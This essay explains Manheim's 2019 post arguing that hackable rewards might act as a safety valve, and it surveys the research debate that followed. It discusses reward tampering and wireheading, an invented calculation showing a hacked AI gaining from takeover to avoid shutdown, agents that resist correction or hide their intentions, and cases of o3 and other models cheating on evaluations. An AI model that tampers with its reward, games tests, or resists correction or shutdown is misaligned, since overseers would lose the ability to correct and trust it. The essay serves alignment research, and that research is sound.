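# The 2019 post "Hackable Rewards as a Safety Valve?" and wireheading as containment

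## What the post argues

"Hackable Rewards as a Safety Valve?" is a short essay that David Manheim published on 10 September 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on making AI systems do what people intend. Many AI systems learn by earning a numerical score, and a capable enough system may find that the easiest way to get a high score is to tamper with the scoring mechanism. Researchers usually treat this as a fault to fix. Manheim suggested that the fault might also protect people, because an AI that can give itself a perfect score has little to gain from doing anything more dangerous or from becoming more intelligent. If so, partly fixing the fault could be worse than leaving it alone.

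The essay has four paragraphs and drew sixteen comments. In his replies, Manheim restated his claim in a noticeably different form. He came to the subject from related problems. In *All of Davidmanheim's Comments + Replies*, the forum's archive of his remarks, he refers to his papers on failures among multiple AI agents and on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people optimise it.

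### Reward and the ways to hack it

The argument concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives a number after it acts and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. The number comes from a reward function. *Reward Functions*, a glossary entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines this as a mathematical function that assigns values to states of the world, or to pairs of a state and an action. The designer has a task in mind, but the learning algorithm works only with the number, so the result depends on how well the number represents the task.

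Reward hacking is getting a high reward without doing what the designer intended, and it takes two forms.

In reward gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function without changing the function. Suppose someone wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and cares about them equally, but gives a cleaning robot a reward function with one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1, while cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Not every omission causes this problem. If the function gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, one clean room never scores higher than two, because any single room scores at most 1 and any pair scores at least 1.

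Reward tampering goes further, in that the agent changes the process that produces the reward or the inputs to that process. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, 2019) gives a small example, and is very probably the DeepMind blog post that Manheim says he had been reading. An agent moves around a grid collecting objects. The user wants diamonds, and at first diamonds carry the reward, but the agent can push a word on the board so that rocks carry it instead. Since the grid has more rocks than diamonds, the agent scores best by pushing the word and then gathering rocks. A more realistic equivalent of pushing the word would be breaking into the computer that holds the reward function. The line between gaming and tampering is less sharp than it looks from the definitions. The grid borrows from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where players normally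 push words to change the rules, so whether the move counts as tampering depends on what the designer intended.

Wireheading is the extreme case. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* compares it to an agent reaching into its own head and turning up a counter that registers how satisfied it is, without achieving anything outside. The word comes from experiments on rats. Hibbard (2013) recounts in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that Olds and Milner reported in 1954 on a rat that pushed a bar to send current through a wire into the reward centre of its own brain. LessWrong's *Wireheading* notes a looser usage that includes drugs and gambling, but in the debate over Manheim's essay the word mostly means an AI taking control of its own reward.

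Language models provide a modern example. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work on three tasks. When a model's own grade determined its reward, the grades rose substantially without a matching rise in accuracy, most clearly on ambiguous tasks such as summarising a text.

### The research Manheim had in view

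Everitt, Kumar and Hutter wanted to remove the incentive to tamper, and their proposal shows what Manheim was worried about. Write f₀ for the reward function in force at the start, fₜ for whatever function is in force at step t, and xₜ for the state of the world at that step. An ordinary reward maximiser, an agent that picks actions by the future reward it expects to receive, looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

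f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_T(x_T).

Because the agent's own actions can change the later functions, changing them is one more way to raise the total. The proposed replacement, current-reward-function optimisation, has the agent rate every future state by the function it has now:

f₀(x₁) + f₀(x₂) + … + f₀(x_T).

If the grid has ten rocks and three diamonds, and each object of the rewarded kind is worth one point, the ordinary agent pushes the word because it can then earn 10 points from rocks, compared with 3 from diamonds if it leaves the word alone. The modified agent judges both options by its present goals, which give rocks 0 points and diamonds 3, so it collects the diamonds. It now behaves like a utility maximiser, an agent that chooses actions by how well the resulting state of the world meets its present goals.

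With this fix, a version of the agent that foresees how changing its reward function would change its later behaviour has a motive to keep the current function, and might resist its designers when they try to correct a mistake. Manheim had a different, broader worry. He thought this type of research could backfire precisely by making AI uninterested in tampering, and he named as examples work on robust alignment and on embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about).

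### The argument, step by step

Manheim started from a joke by Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. Bach had announced on Twitter a "Lebowski theorem", according to which no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". The name alludes to the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids exertion wherever he can. The blogger Jason Kottke passed the remark on, and Manheim took it from Carlos Perez, a writer on AI. Nobody has proved the theorem, and Bach gave no model of the agent and no measure of what makes one task harder than another. The word "bother" also implies a dislike of effort, but a reward maximiser cares about effort only so far as effort reduces its reward.

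Manheim stated his confidence in most of his claims, which makes the post easier to assess than many similar essays. He was moderately confident in the argument as a whole, and more confident in the earlier claims than in the later ones.

Manheim starts by claiming, with "fairly high confidence", that an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its reward function than to reach its objective by manipulating the world in some more distant way. Theory gives this a fair amount of support, at least for reward maximisers. Hibbard describes a 2011 paper in which Ring and Orseau gave reinforcement learning agents access to a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent's action raise the reward it observes, and showed that the agents will choose to use it. Africa and Ting later worked out when controlling the reward channel is strictly better than working on the task, in a standard decision model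 where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. However, both results compare tampering with honest work, while Manheim compares it with large-scale harm, and an agent could both tamper and cause such harm.

Manheim reasoned that once an AI is clever enough to spend its time hacking its reward, developing greater intelligence would be wasted effort. The possibility of hacking would then act as the "safety valve" of the title, like the valve that releases steam from a boiler before the pressure can burst it. He called the valve "mild" and added that machine learning would plausibly reach human-level intelligence only if people closed it too tightly. The whole argument depends on this step, which is the only major one to which he gave no confidence level of its own.

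After people close the valve by blocking reward hacking, Manheim expected an AI at around human level to "munchkin" the system, a term from role-playing games for a player who combs the rules for loopholes. Stopping it would be a computer security problem, and he cited the cryptographers' commonplace that anyone can build a system they cannot break themselves, but building one that others cannot break is very hard. He inferred, while marking this as more speculative, that an AI that was only mildly superintelligent would probably defeat even the best protection. He allowed one exception, for an AI so well aligned that it does not want to hack its objective.

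Manheim concluded that moderate progress in AI safety may be far more dangerous than very little progress. This was the most speculative of his four claims, but he still held it "with some confidence". He called the dangerous middle an "unsafe uncanny valley", after the idea in robotics that an almost human figure disturbs people more than a crude or perfect one. In his account, AI systems find an easy hack early and get no further if there is very little safety work, and do not try to hack at all if there is a great deal. In between, designers have blocked the easy hacks, so the systems grow past human ability and then defeat whatever protection remains. Manheim asked how near the field was to this valley and how wide it might be, but estimated neither.

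### Two claims in one

The post conflates two claims, though the evidence for one may not support the other. The behavioural claim is that an AI able to hack its reward will do that and nothing more dangerous, however capable it is. The Lebowski theorem is a claim of this kind, since it is about superintelligent AI, and so is Manheim's statement that tampering is more likely than distant harm. The developmental claim is that AI whose builders gave no thought to safety gets stuck hacking its reward before it becomes very capable. This claim implies nothing about how a superintelligent reward hacker would act, because it holds that such training never produces one.

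The behavioural reading fits badly with the essay's ending. Suppose a mildly superintelligent AI breaks through the protection around its reward. If reward-hacking AI is harmless at every level of ability, the breach is good news, because the AI gives itself a perfect score and leaves the world alone. But Manheim plainly regards the breach as the dangerous event. That makes sense only if capable AI is a threat even when it can reach its reward, in which case people were safe beforehand only because the AI was still weak. So the uncanny valley argument works only on the developmental reading, although the quotation at the top of the essay suggests the behavioural one.

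Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to these forums, doubted that the behavioural version offered much of a safety valve. He suggested that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward might want to protect the hacked signal from everyone else, including its operators, and that this might mean taking over the world. If it had no such motive, its builders would probably shut it down and try another design.

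Manheim replied that "superintelligence is a result of training, not a starting condition." He conceded that a superintelligent AI would do bad things unless it was robustly aligned. But to build one, people must first get a weaker system through training without it wireheading, and he doubted that this was possible for a system not designed with safety in mind. He thought such a system might always be more likely to find a way to hack its reward than to gain intelligence. He also broadened what counts as a hack, since the system need not reach its reward function directly and could use "whatever channel is cheapest". This includes reward gaming as well as tampering, which makes the claim much more plausible, because a flawed reward function is far easier to exploit than a secured computer. Wei Dai agreed that this version made more sense than the Lebowski theorem, and said that his first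 comment had mostly been aimed at the theorem.

The reply also changed the target of the criticism. The essay questions research that makes AI uninterested in tampering. In the comments, Manheim said that work to make easily subverted channels harder to reach, done by people who are not thinking about superintelligence, looked like a net negative. Restricting access to the reward function leaves the agent as eager to hack as before, and by Manheim's own reasoning about security, a somewhat cleverer agent will get past the restriction. Changing what the agent wants, if it works, is the exception he had written into his argument. The later target is therefore more consistent with that argument, but it makes a proposal like current-reward-function optimisation hard to classify. If the method completely removed the motive to hack, and f₀ were also a good description of what people want, it would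 get the field across the valley. But an agent that keeps faithfully to a bad f₀ has lost its interest in the easy hack and will pursue the bad goal out in the world.

Asked what should follow in practice, Manheim said he had mostly wanted to record a consideration he had not seen before, one that bears on how to divide effort within AI safety. He then speculated, with what he labelled low confidence, that some safety work might be making a sudden runaway growth in machine intelligence ("foom", in the field's slang) more likely. He meant the work of people who doubt that foom will come soon and worry more about misaligned systems near the human level. He suggested that research on safer self-driving cars, or on limiting the side effects of an AI's actions, could plausibly do net harm "if done poorly", whereas most people would assume that at worst it would do nothing.

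### Earlier and later versions

Part of Manheim's idea had appeared before. Wei Dai pointed him to a related 2012 forum discussion about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent devised years earlier by Marcus Hutter, one of the three researchers behind the rocks-and-diamonds grid. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, favouring simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it because it would need unlimited computation, but it shows how a reward maximiser would behave if intelligence were no constraint. One argument in the 2012 discussion was that AIXI would fail because its decision theory is incorrect, and Wei Dai explained that this referred partly to a reward maximiser hacking its reward. That anticipates Manheim's premise, but Wei Dai did not say the older discussion had also inferred that safety research might do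 harm by removing the failure.

Big Tony (2022) reached a similar idea independently in the LessWrong post *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, and learned of Manheim's essay only afterwards. He asked why a superintelligent agent would take over the world to raise a number it could simply edit. He expected advanced AI most often to "brick" itself during development, becoming unresponsive and uninterested in anything else. Both writers thought that developers would need special safeguards to prevent this, and that a sufficiently intelligent system would break them. Big Tony expected the AI to brick itself once it had done so, which means wireheading would still act as a safety valve, but at a higher level of ability. Manheim thought the danger would begin when the safeguards broke.

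## Whether an AI that controls its reward would stay harmless

The behavioural reading is right only if a capable AI loses interest in everything else once it has hacked its reward, as Big Tony expected. Wei Dai objected that the AI would still have to stop people from switching it off or restoring the original reward. The only sure protection he could see was for the AI to leave no other agents in the universe except ones aligned with itself.

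### What a perfect score leaves to gain

An invented example shows how this incentive works. Suppose an AI has hacked its reward and now receives 1 point per step, the highest score possible. At each step there is a 10% chance that people shut it down, after which it receives nothing. The AI has a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that a point one step from now counts for 0.99 of a point today. If it sits still, the expected value of its future is

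1 + (0.99 × 0.9) + (0.99 × 0.9)² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 9.2.

Now suppose the AI can instead spend ten steps, earning nothing, on a takeover that works half the time. Success ends the shutdown risk for good, and failure of any kind leaves the AI with nothing. A secure stream of 1 point per step is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the attempt is worth

0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ × 100 ≈ 45.

The takeover is worth almost five times as much as sitting still, although the AI already has a perfect score.

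The better choice depends on these numbers. With the rest unchanged, the takeover is better than sitting still once the shutdown risk exceeds about 1.2% per step. If the risk stays at 10%, the takeover is better when its chance of success is above about 10%, and an AI too weak to reach that would do better to sit still. Discounting future reward heavily can also make sitting still the better choice. With a discount factor of 0.5, sitting still is worth 1.8 and the takeover 0.001. The takeover becomes better at a discount factor above about 0.96.

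The example favors the safety valve in one respect, because it assumes the AI gives up its reward during the takeover attempt. An AI that had fixed its score at 1 could probably keep collecting reward while it worked on the takeover. The AI would also still have an incentive to reduce its risk of shutdown after it was fairly secure. Its reward per step is already at the maximum, so it can only gain by becoming more secure, and cutting the shutdown risk from 0.1% to 0.01% per step raises the value of its future from 91 to 99.

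### Why the AI would not simply fool itself

Another commenter replied to Wei Dai that taking over the universe was far more work than necessary. An AI willing to hack its reward, the commenter argued, could also hack its expectation operator, the part that averages over possible futures, so that it predicted certain survival.

Wei Dai answered that it is very easy to build an AI that would not do this, because the AI only has to judge the change with its current expectation operator. In the invented example, editing the forecast leaves the real shutdown risk at 10%. The AI's current forecast includes that risk, so it values the edit at 9.2, the same as sitting still, and prefers the takeover at 45. The AI would see no need to defend itself after the edit, but its current forecast gives it no reason to make the edit.

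The commenter then asked why the same reasoning would not stop an AI from changing its reward function. Wei Dai answered that it does stop a utility maximiser. An AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible could rewrite its utility function to return the largest number its computer can store. It leaves the function alone because the result would be a world with few paperclips, which is a bad outcome by its present function. A reward maximiser has no such function inside it. It forecasts how much reward will arrive from outside, so it expects very high reward from rewriting the reward function, and even more if it also takes over so that nobody can change the function back.

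A further comment put the difference in symbols. A utility maximiser chooses its policy π, its rule for acting, to maximise

E[U(x) | π],

the expected utility of the states of the world x that the policy may bring about. The function U belongs to the agent, and the policy matters only through its effect on x. A reward maximiser chooses π to maximise E[R | π], where R is the reward it receives. Whatever turns events into R is part of the agent's surroundings. The agent usually has to learn how that process works, and it may find a way to change it.

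### Which changes would leave an AI passive

The commenters applied the distinction to a robot that maximises blue. A utility-maximising version counts the blue things in its model of the world, so it has no reason to hold a blue screen in front of its camera. A reward-maximising version, whose reward is the number of blue pixels the camera records, will hold up the screen and then try to stop anyone from taking it away. The commenter who had raised the expectation operator agreed that Wei Dai's argument applied to this second robot. But the commenter thought the robot had simply been given a very poor goal, and did not regard its behaviour as true wireheading, because it had changed nothing in itself and was working as well as before.

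The commenter imagined a robot that rewrites its own code so that the routine for counting blue pixels returns a large number whatever the camera sees. The commenter thought such a robot would have no further reason to worry about the rest of the world. That depends on how much of the code the edit affects. If the robot still adds up its rewards over future steps, and the routine returns the large number only while the robot is running, then shutdown still cuts off its reward and the robot has as much reason to resist it as before. If the edit instead makes the robot give every whole plan the same score, it has no reason to prefer takeover to sitting still, but its behaviour would still depend on how its code chooses between tied plans.

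It is hard to see why a robot that understood this second edit would make it. The comments explained how it could happen by accident. A robot that does not realise its own program is part of the world might notice that a large number at a certain place in a running program coincides with high reward. It would then set that number high and alter itself without intending to. One participant asked whether an AI would ever do this on purpose, but nobody in the thread settled the question.

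*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, summarises a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who concluded that an agent's changes to itself are harmless if, and only if, it judges possible futures by its current utility function. They found a danger in "hedonistic" agents, which rate each future by whatever utility function they will have by then and so can deliberately give themselves a goal that is easier to satisfy. If people might later restore the old goal, such an agent has reason to stop them, which brings back Wei Dai's problem. "Harmless" also has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about the safety valve. It means only that the agent will not corrupt its own goals, so a paperclip maximiser that keeps its goal intact could still be very dangerous.

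### The best case for the Lebowski theorem

*The Lebowski Theorem*, a 2022 LessWrong post, defends Bach's joke more fully. It belongs to a series that set out to read arguments against AI catastrophe charitably, and its author endorsed neither side. The post borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which an AI built to maximise human smiles covers the solar system with tiny molecular smiley faces. An AI able to do that could much more easily feed its cameras pictures of smiles, raise the smile counter directly, or bribe someone to change its code. The post argues that for any catastrophe, one can think of a hack that is faster and more likely to work, so the AI will probably choose the hack.

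The post then gives the standard reply, from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. He imagined a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins, recorded in a counter. The machine could increase the counter without playing. But if its internal model represents chess and winning correctly, it will predict that this wins no extra games, and it will work hard to protect itself from such a change. Hibbard reasoned similarly about himself. He does not become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his family. He added that this protection requires an accurate model of the world, and that an agent without one will have much simpler accidents, such as drying its hair with a pistol.

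The 2022 post gives the defender two answers to Omohundro. First, the designers rewarded the machine for the counter, so there is no reason to expect it to care about "real" chess. Second, the critics treat alignment as both very hard and very easy. If a machine can understand winning at chess so well that it rejects every clever way to cheat, people should be able to give it an equally robust understanding of avoiding disaster.

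The first answer works against Omohundro if the machine aims at the counter. But then the machine is a reward maximiser, and the post compares only how hard it is to reach a high score, while Wei Dai's objection is about how hard it is to keep one. A commenter on the 2022 post argued that people would turn off an AI within days if it hacked its reward directly, whereas an AI that built another AI to maximise its reward could stay at the maximum until the sun burns out. If the machine aims at something outside the counter, it has no reason to hack it, and its goal may still be a bad one. The same commenter thought an AI might well end up with a goal only loosely correlated with its reward, and fill the universe with chessboards piled high with nanoscale pieces.

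The second answer is weaker. To protect its goal, an agent needs to have one and to foresee what would change it, but the goal need not be one that people would approve of. Choosing and specifying a goal they would approve of is the difficult part. The post adds that people will have many chances to get the safeguards wrong, and that any one failure could be catastrophic.

Another comment on the post suggests that even a utility maximiser might become passive, by taking the easiest shortcut that it does not recognise as cheating. A paperclip maximiser, for example, could conclude that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop. The commenter warned that this could still be dangerous. The passivity would also be a lucky result of the AI's beliefs, unrelated to how easily it can reach its reward.

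### The delusion box and the survival agent

A formal version of the argument that hacking leads to self-protection appeared eight years before Manheim's post, in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The paper describes an agent closely based on AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, and gives it the delusion box. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through the box. The agent writes the program that the box runs, which at first changes nothing.

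Let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using the box. Using the box to set every reward to 1 is worth more than P. Leaving the box alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would otherwise earn a perfect score in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

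P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the threshold is two-thirds. If it earns 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so an agent that earns more from honest work may need to be surer that the box exists. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard pointed out that such arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau themselves mostly called their results "statements" supported by "arguments".

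Up to this point the agent is immortal and loses nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau next made its code part of the environment, where outside events can overwrite it. They argued that under certain conditions the reward maximiser then behaves identically to a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code. Once the reward maximiser has set the box to 1, it receives full reward for as long as its code survives. The only other program in their simplified model is a "simpleton" that sets the reward to 0, so the agent maximises its reward by preserving its code.

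This equivalence holds for an agent that already knows how its environment works, though Ring and Orseau thought it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would eventually behave the same way. It also requires that true information about the world still reach the agent alongside the false reward. With that information, the agent can still reason and watch for threats, unlike the drug user it seems to resemble. Ring and Orseau also studied agents that seek a fixed goal or try to predict their observations. These agents have to replace the true information to delude themselves, which blinds them to the real world. A blinded agent comes closer to the idle AI of the Lebowski theorem, but it has to give up some of its delusion to see danger coming.

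A survival agent need not try to take over the world. Ring and Orseau mention that a goal-seeking agent could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. They also argue that in some environments a survival agent will stop exploring once it learns that certain actions lead to the deletion of its code. Such an agent might be timid. The model supports Wei Dai's claim that a hacked AI would protect itself, but it does not show that the AI would do so by seizing control.

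### From self-protection to takeover

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue for that further step. They first explain why an agent would come to care about the reward signal. Suppose people send a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world, and leave the agent to work out what satisfied them. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent has received fits both this explanation and the intended one. The agent then has an incentive to interfere with how the reward reaches it.

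The argument needs six assumptions. The first is that a sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person. The next three are that it sensibly weighs the benefits of learning against the downsides, that it has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended, and that it can test the two explanations without giving up much. The last two, which extend the argument from tampering to catastrophe, are that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any winnable game.

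Under those conditions, the danger comes from competition for resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for things like growing food. This fits the invented example, in which even a fairly secure AI gains by reducing its risk further. But the argument also relies on the agent continuing to find useful ways to spend energy on its security, and on its caring about very small improvements. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

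Cohen estimated the risk in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He gave a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent whose builders did not try to avoid the six assumptions would violate at least one of them anyway. After adding other routes to survival, using figures he considered optimistic, he put the chance of existential catastrophe at 39% or more. These figures are personal judgements, and critics dispute whether trained systems would aim at reward at all. Cohen also limited his claim to AI capable of taking over the world. He did not expect human-level AI to threaten human existence, except by helping to build something more advanced. Such an AI is like the one in the example whose takeover would almost certainly fail.

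Designers may be able to avoid the problem on purpose. Cohen and colleagues discuss several approaches, including imitating people and making the agent myopic, so that it ignores the distant future, and they raise concerns about each. Designers could make an agent myopic by choosing a low discount factor, like the 0.5 in the invented example. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes one such attempt, a system called BoMAI that is meant to end up with no ambition for power in the outside world, although its algorithm takes too much computation to run. These approaches give little support to Manheim's valve, which is supposed to work on AI whose builders gave no thought to safety.

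A capable agent might also delay the hack. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI expecting people to shut it down for tampering would wait until it had a workable plan to take over. In the meantime it would hide its intentions and gather power. If so, the prospect of hacking its reward would give an AI a motive to deceive its builders before any hack took place, and it would appear to them to be doing its job.

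### The current in the wire

The last commenter on Manheim's post tried to work out when a wireheading AI would stay harmless. The commenter imagined an AI that had learned in training to value the flow of current in a particular wire, because current in the reward wire had always accompanied reward. Its best long-term plan would be to take over the universe, store all its energy and gradually turn it into electricity for the wire. The AI might destroy itself first if it gained access to its own workings before it understood what it was or thought about the distant future. A sufficiently short-sighted AI might also prefer a high-voltage surge now to a slow conquest. The commenter thought developers would have to be fairly precise to get either result.

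Even an AI that destroyed itself might leave a danger behind. Suppose that, before it could modify itself, it could write programs on another computer and knew enough to design an AI. It could create a helper whose goal was to maintain the current in the original machine's wire. The helper could pursue that goal without damaging itself. After the first AI burned out, the helper would recover its circuit boards and devote the resources of the universe to protecting and powering them.

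The commenter concluded that wireheading AI is only slightly less certain to kill everyone than other unsafe AI, and gave 90% versus 99.9% as an illustration. The commenter described the argument as a set of intuitions and did not derive these figures. Taken literally, they would mean a hundredfold increase in humanity's chance of survival, from 0.1% to 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the commenter's view that the effect has little or no strategic importance. That view makes more sense given another point in the comment, which Wei Dai had also made, that if the first AI destroyed itself, somebody would soon build another.

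## Whether reward hacking would keep AI from becoming more capable

The developmental reading avoids most of these problems, because it concerns AI that gets stuck on an easy hack before it becomes very capable. Wei Dai doubted that the people building AI would leave it stuck.

### What builders do with a hacked AI

He argued that a builder whose AI hacks its reward will probably shut it down and try a different design. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to have reached its destination, and stops driving. The parked car poses little danger, but nobody would buy it, so the manufacturer would fix the bug and continue training.

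Reward hacking therefore works as a safety valve only if it stops every attempt by every builder. Suppose, for illustration, that each new design has a 5% chance of getting past its easy hacks and becoming very capable. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real builders would probably improve their odds, because they would learn from each failure which hack to block. One commenter thought that, ideally, builders would keep making wireheading harder until the AI killed them and wireheaded itself, hopefully without killing everyone else. If so, ordinary trial and error would lead into Manheim's uncanny valley even without safety research.

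Wei Dai also asked how Manheim could expect anyone to leave an easily hacked reward unfixed. He argued that people want AI that does something other than hack its reward, so developers will secure the channels the AI exploits even if safety researchers refuse to help. He did not expect the extra work to slow them down much.

Manheim did not dispute this, and replied only that the effect should still influence the field's priorities. But Wei Dai's objection weakens that conclusion too. If companies would do the hardening anyway, a safety researcher who does it first mostly makes it happen sooner, which can do only limited harm or good. Manheim's worry applies more to work that companies might not do on their own, such as changing what an AI has reason to want.

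### Removing the motive to tamper

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt and his co-authors agreed with Manheim that barriers would not hold, writing that isolating or encrypting the reward function would probably fail against a sufficiently capable agent. They proposed current-reward-function optimisation so that the agent would have no reason to attack the barrier.

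To check that the motive is gone, they draw a causal influence diagram, a map of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark the agent's choices and its rewards. An agent can have a motive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its choices, through that thing, to a reward. Even then, the agent may have no such motive, because the influence may turn out to make no difference.

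For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the diagram contains two kinds of chain from an action to the reward. One passes through the state of the world, as when the agent moves a diamond to the right place. The other, which is tampering, passes through the later reward function. An agent that scores every future state with its current reward function has no chain of the second kind, because its actions can't change the function it already has.

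Experiments on the rocks-and-diamonds grid supported this, but the modified agent must be able to work out what reward its current function would give in situations that have not happened. The researchers thought that most algorithms that plan with a model of the world could adopt the method fairly easily, but that it might be harder for algorithms without such a model. Companies mostly use the second kind to train language models, so this fix is unlikely to explain how today's AI became so capable.

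Everitt and colleagues later made the grid a better test of Manheim's worry by starting the agent with the wrong reward function. The user wants diamonds in a goal area, but the function initially rewards rocks. The agent can step on certain squares to switch the reward for each kind of object between +1 and −1. The user corrects the function to reward diamonds and penalise rocks if the agent passes by.

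An ordinary reward maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects every object. It has hacked its reward, but it keeps working because its score still depends on how many objects reach the goal. Manheim's safety valve requires an idle AI, and only a hack that makes the score independent of what happens in the world could produce one.

The modified agent's behavior depends on how it plans. If it considers that a new reward function would change its own later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. It does so because, in the diagram, a chain still runs from its present action to the later reward function, then to its later actions, and then to the state of the world, which it scores by today's function. If it instead plans as though today's function will govern all its future actions, that chain disappears. The agent then neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, so the user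 corrects it on the way and it gathers diamonds.

The rock gatherer is a small version of what Manheim feared, because it has no incentive to take an easy hack and it protects a bad goal from the person trying to fix it. The diamond gatherer has no incentive to tamper either, but it accepts the correction. So removing the incentive is not enough to put an agent in the valley. The danger depends on whether people can still change the reward function and whether they notice that it is wrong. Without correction, the diamond gatherer would gather rocks too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function.

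Their guarantees also rest on assumptions that may fail outside a grid. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others can inspect the function, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

### From hacking a computer to manipulating a person

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, had described the same fix in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), along with the difficulty that follows it. In his terms, the "easy problem of wireheading" is a reward maximiser's incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward, and an "observation-utility agent" avoids this problem by judging plans with its present utility function. Everitt confirmed that this agent corresponds to one using current-reward-function optimisation, and that the easy problem corresponds to tampering with the reward function.

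Demski's "hard problem" arises because designers cannot write down everything people want. They can have the agent learn it from people, but then they must define something like how much a person likes a plan. The agent can usually change that, for example by manipulating the person. Everitt called this feedback tampering. Feedback tampering supports Manheim's argument better than the rock gatherer does. An AI that edits a number in its own memory may do little direct damage, but one that no longer pursues the number and gains from manipulating people could do a great deal. Fixing only the easy problem could therefore replace a fairly harmless hack with a harmful one.

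Demski described a hypothetical system that learns from examples to recognise successful bridge-building. It could fool itself by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Designers can label that trick a failure in the training data, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the part that recognises bridges stays fixed. They could instead define the goal over the system's model of the physical world, so that the system rejects the video because no bridge gets built. But the system might then conclude that "building a bridge" means producing the situations that people labelled as bridges in training. This interpretation fits the labels at least as well as the intended one, and no further negative example can correct it, because an example that contradicted it would have to be labelled both a success and a failure.

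He also considered approval-directed agents, which choose each action by whether people would approve of it, without planning ahead to maximise approval. This reduces the incentive to manipulate people over time, but the agent still needs a trustworthy model of human judgement and might lose out to systems that do plan ahead. Demski expected researchers to add patch after patch until a change of perspective made the patches unnecessary, and then to start patching more important problems. If he is right, the field may have to cross several valleys.

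All of these designs need a boundary between the reward function and the rest of the world. Flo, who reviewed the 2019 work, thought the method needed a very sharp boundary but that real problems would have a fuzzy one. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought the grid itself showed the difficulty, because he would have considered pushing the word a perfectly legitimate way to play. The revised paper partly accepts the point. It defines tampering by the conditions the designer assumes will hold, and notes that a standard mathematical description of the environment does not include those conditions.

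*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) describes a case where the boundary would be hard to draw. OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program, which a test scored by its running time. In one attempt, o3 decided to alter the time measurements. The clock was part of both the environment in which the program ran and the process that produced the score.

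### The record of 2025 and 2026

Models have become much more capable even as their reward hacking has become more deliberate. This contradicts the strong form of the developmental reading, under which models that learned to hack their rewards would have stopped improving. The 2025 post argues that earlier systems mostly stumbled on hacks through trial and error, while newer ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and then cheat on purpose. In a more recent case from *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer and widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

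The evaluation organisation METR found attempted reward hacking in 1–2% of o3's task attempts, according to the 2025 post. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reported cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours. These figures do not show a trend, because the first covers all attempts and the second covers only apparent successes on long tasks. But METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

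METR measures capability by a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was 11.3 hours if every cheating attempt counted as a failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and it had changed its set of tasks between the two models. Still, even the lowest figure, which counts cheating as failure, is about four times the earlier model's. More broadly, *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024.

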